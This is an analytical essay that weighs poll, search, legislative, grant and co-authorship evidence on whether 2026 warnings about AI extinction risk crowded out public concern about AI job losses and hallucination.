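Expectations about jobs have worsened. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among people aged 18–29, the share rose from 62% to 75%. The Pew Research Center also found that the share expecting fewer jobs rose, from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, October 2026) reported on a survey of more than 7,300 adults who expected AI to make the economy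 grow but not to create jobs.

Concern about extinction also grew over a similar period, but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals worried about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

These trends make it hard to believe that one fear simply replaces the other. But like the hearings, they can't show how fast worry about jobs would have grown without worry about catastrophe. They also measure worry, not attention, and the pandemic studies suggest that attention is scarcer.

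### News coverage and searches

There is little evidence on whether news coverage of catastrophic AI risk displaces coverage of hallucination and job loss. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 study of British headlines by Roe and Perkins for the claim that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes. But a count of alarming headlines doesn't show what editors would have printed instead. A story about superintelligence might replace one about trainee lawyers, or one unrelated to AI.

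Google searches give some idea of what people look for after reading the news. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when researchers and executives published their one-sentence statement, but remained rare. Britain's AI safety summit that November had little effect on searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when the media reported on the suicide of a 16-year-old Californian who had used a chatbot.

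Searches for "AI extinction" rose a little at the same time. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the rise to coverage of the suicide, which suggests that a present harm can increase interest in a speculative one. However, they acknowledge that search data are volatile and a poor guide to lasting concern.

A better study would count weekly news stories about AI and jobs, AI errors, and human extinction from AI over several years. It would then test whether stories about jobs and errors became rarer when stories about extinction became more common. Nobody seems to have published such a count for 2026.

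### Bills and hearings

Legislators proposed many more AI bills in 2023, the year the risk of extinction from AI became front-page news. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that members of Congress proposed 181 AI bills that year, up from 88 in 2022. State legislators introduced 191, an increase of 440%, which implies about 35 the year before. They passed 14 of the 191.

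The totals aren't divided by type of harm, but the state laws that Hatz and colleagues describe were about AI already in use. Arizona, Minnesota and Texas passed laws on AI in policing. Six states limited the use of AI to profile people, and three passed laws on deepfakes or other AI-generated content in political advertising. None of these laws was about extinction, hallucination or junior hiring.

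Hatz and colleagues also surveyed 524 local officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. Most expected AI to harm jobs and increase misinformation, and most favored policies to deal with unemployment caused by AI. Support for regulation grew between the two surveys, especially among Republicans. The obvious reason is the release of ChatGPT between the surveys, which drew attention to every kind of AI harm at once. The figures therefore can't isolate the effect of warnings about extinction.

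International meetings are a better place to look for one concern displacing the other, because their agendas are short. At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The fourth covered threats to democracy, civil rights and equality. The organizers said other international and national bodies were better placed to deal with present harms, so a test for displacement would have to include those bodies' agendas.

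To test the distraction argument today, researchers would need to count bills and hearings by the harm they address, for several years before and after September 2026. No published count seems to do this. Researchers would also need to follow the bills to a vote, because Leicht expects clauses on catastrophic risk to be dropped in the final bargaining.

### Grants

Funding is easier to measure than attention, but most of the figures are old. In 2021, the Ford Foundation, a major funder of work on AI's present harms, granted the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it granted the group $1.33 million over three years, raising its support from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. Its grants to Timnit Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year over the same period. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies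 promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, without saying over how many years.

These grants are evidence against the idea that talk of extinction immediately took money away from these groups. But foundations take months to decide on a grant, so they may have discussed the August awards before the statement. Donors may also have given more because ChatGPT made all AI research fashionable. The grants predate the warnings of September 2026, so they don't show how donors reacted to those warnings.

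They also provide little evidence about the two harms compared here, because both organizations are known mainly for their work on bias. Researchers at AI companies did much of the work on hallucination described earlier, and their budgets depend on what the companies want to sell. A developer has a commercial reason to reduce invented citations regardless of foundations' views on extinction risk.

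### Who works with whom

Researchers who study present harms usually call their field AI ethics, and those who study catastrophic risk usually call theirs AI safety. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how often the two groups work together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 used only safety keywords, 2,959 used only ethics keywords, and 609 used both.

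In the best-known result, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The share would have been about 51% if the safety and ethics authors had chosen partners at random. A chain of five or fewer co-author links also connects a given safety author to a given ethics author only 16.9% of the time, compared with 21.5% if the field labels were assigned at random.

But the 83.1% leaves out authors who had worked on both subjects, who made up 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. That is about 2.8 collaborations within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every one between the two groups. Together, 4.9 out of 5.9 is 83.1%, so the calculation includes only those two groups.

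The divide is therefore between the specialists on each side, and about half of the regular authors fall in between. Because the sorting relied on keywords, some of these authors may only have used a few words from the other field. Even so, the paper's phrase "deeply insular" poorly describes a field in which about half of the regular authors have used the vocabulary of both sides.

Roytburg and Miller also consider the links between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes from one field to the other. But when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 53%. Most research networks depend on a few very productive people, and this one would do so even without a divide between safety and ethics.

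The two fields can work apart without competing, since specialists in one might not switch to the other anyway. Safety and ethics produced nearly equal numbers of papers over the six years, which doesn't suggest that safety had driven out ethics. Together they accounted for about 6% of the papers at these conferences, so either could grow a great deal by displacing papers on other topics.

Roytburg and Miller fear that the split also affects advice to governments. They complain that the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 concentrated on technical control and existential risk and largely neglected bias and fairness. The 2026 edition divides its risks into three groups:

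- Malicious use: AI-generated content and crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions: unreliable systems and loss of control.
- Systemic risks: effects on the labor market and on human autonomy.

The most prominent international report on AI safety covers both of the near-term harms compared here. Hallucination falls under unreliable systems, which is listed next to loss of control, and jobs are a separate topic. Bias has no heading of its own in that list, so the complaint that present harms are neglected applies more strongly to harms other than these two.

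### September 2026 as a natural test

The warnings of September 2026 came suddenly and reached a huge audience, so they could be used to test what happens to other concerns when fear of extinction rises. A good test would need one pollster to have asked about AI and jobs, or about AI errors, in the same words shortly before September 8 and soon afterwards. If the share of people who were worried fell, that would be good evidence for the distraction argument.

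No poll seems to meet all of these conditions. The closest on jobs is a series described in *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026). It gives the share of Americans who are very concerned that people who want work can't find it, in 11 surveys from July 2022, when the share was 27%, to the week of September 28, 2026. The table lists it with the other candidates.

| Source | Question | Timing | Result |
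|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Rothschild | Very concerned that people who want work can't find it | 11 surveys, the last from September 28 to October 4, 2026 | Rising sharply |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? | Published March 30 and September 30, 2026 | 53% said more harm in September, little changed |
| Gallup | Will AI reduce the number of US jobs? | Yearly | 79% in 2026, up six points |
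| Ortutay and Sanders | How important is it that the government protects workers? | Published October 8, 2026 | About 80%, with no earlier figure to compare |

Concern about finding work was rising at a time when it should have been falling if the distraction argument were right. But the survey question doesn't mention AI, and hiring was already weak in 2026 for other reasons. The surveys were also irregularly spaced, so part of the increase may have occurred before Coxon resigned.

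Quinnipiac's question does mention AI, and it was asked both before and after the warnings. It covers all everyday harms, which would include a chatbot's false answers as well as a lost job. The result hardly changed, so the warnings evidently didn't make people less worried about everyday harms, and may not have made them more worried either. But the two polls were six months apart, and opposite changes could have canceled out in that time.

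Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers feared technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. The article appeared on September 15, in the middle of the warnings and a week after Coxon's thread, so most or all of the interviews probably took place before the thread. Its figures provide a baseline for measuring later changes, but they can't show the effect of the warnings. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) found growing concern about jobs in August, which also shows that concern was rising before the warnings.

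Comparing figures from different pollsters before and after September is not a reliable way to tell whether opinion changed. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. In the October AP-NORC poll, the figure was 64%. Read as a trend, the drop would suggest that a month of warnings about extinction had calmed people down, which is hard to believe. More likely, the polls differ in how they recruit respondents and word their questions.

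Polls disagree on how age affects worry about jobs, so a shift of a few points between different polls means very little. The March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found Generation Z the most pessimistic about AI cutting jobs. Two months later, CBS News (2026) found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses.

Pollsters don't seem to have asked the same question about chatbots stating falsehoods both before and after September, so nobody can say whether public concern about hallucination rose or fell. Court records wouldn't show this either, because they count errors and don't measure public concern.

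A YouGov survey series could soon provide evidence on concern about jobs. According to Our World in Data, which publishes research and statistics on global problems, YouGov asks working Americans twice a year how worried they are that their own job will be automated. A release was due around the middle of 2026, and the one after that should be the first to cover the months after the warnings. With only two readings a year, it would still be hard to separate the effect of the warnings from that of layoffs, new AI models and the November elections.

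Another way to test the argument is to compare liberals with conservatives. Since 2023, fear of AI ending humanity has risen by 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. If that fear crowds out other worries, concern about jobs should have grown less among liberals than among conservatives. Researchers could check this with any jobs question that a pollster asked in both years and broke down by ideology. Politics could hide some crowding out, though, because President Trump opposes slowing AI down, and liberals who distrust him may have become more worried about everything to do with AI.
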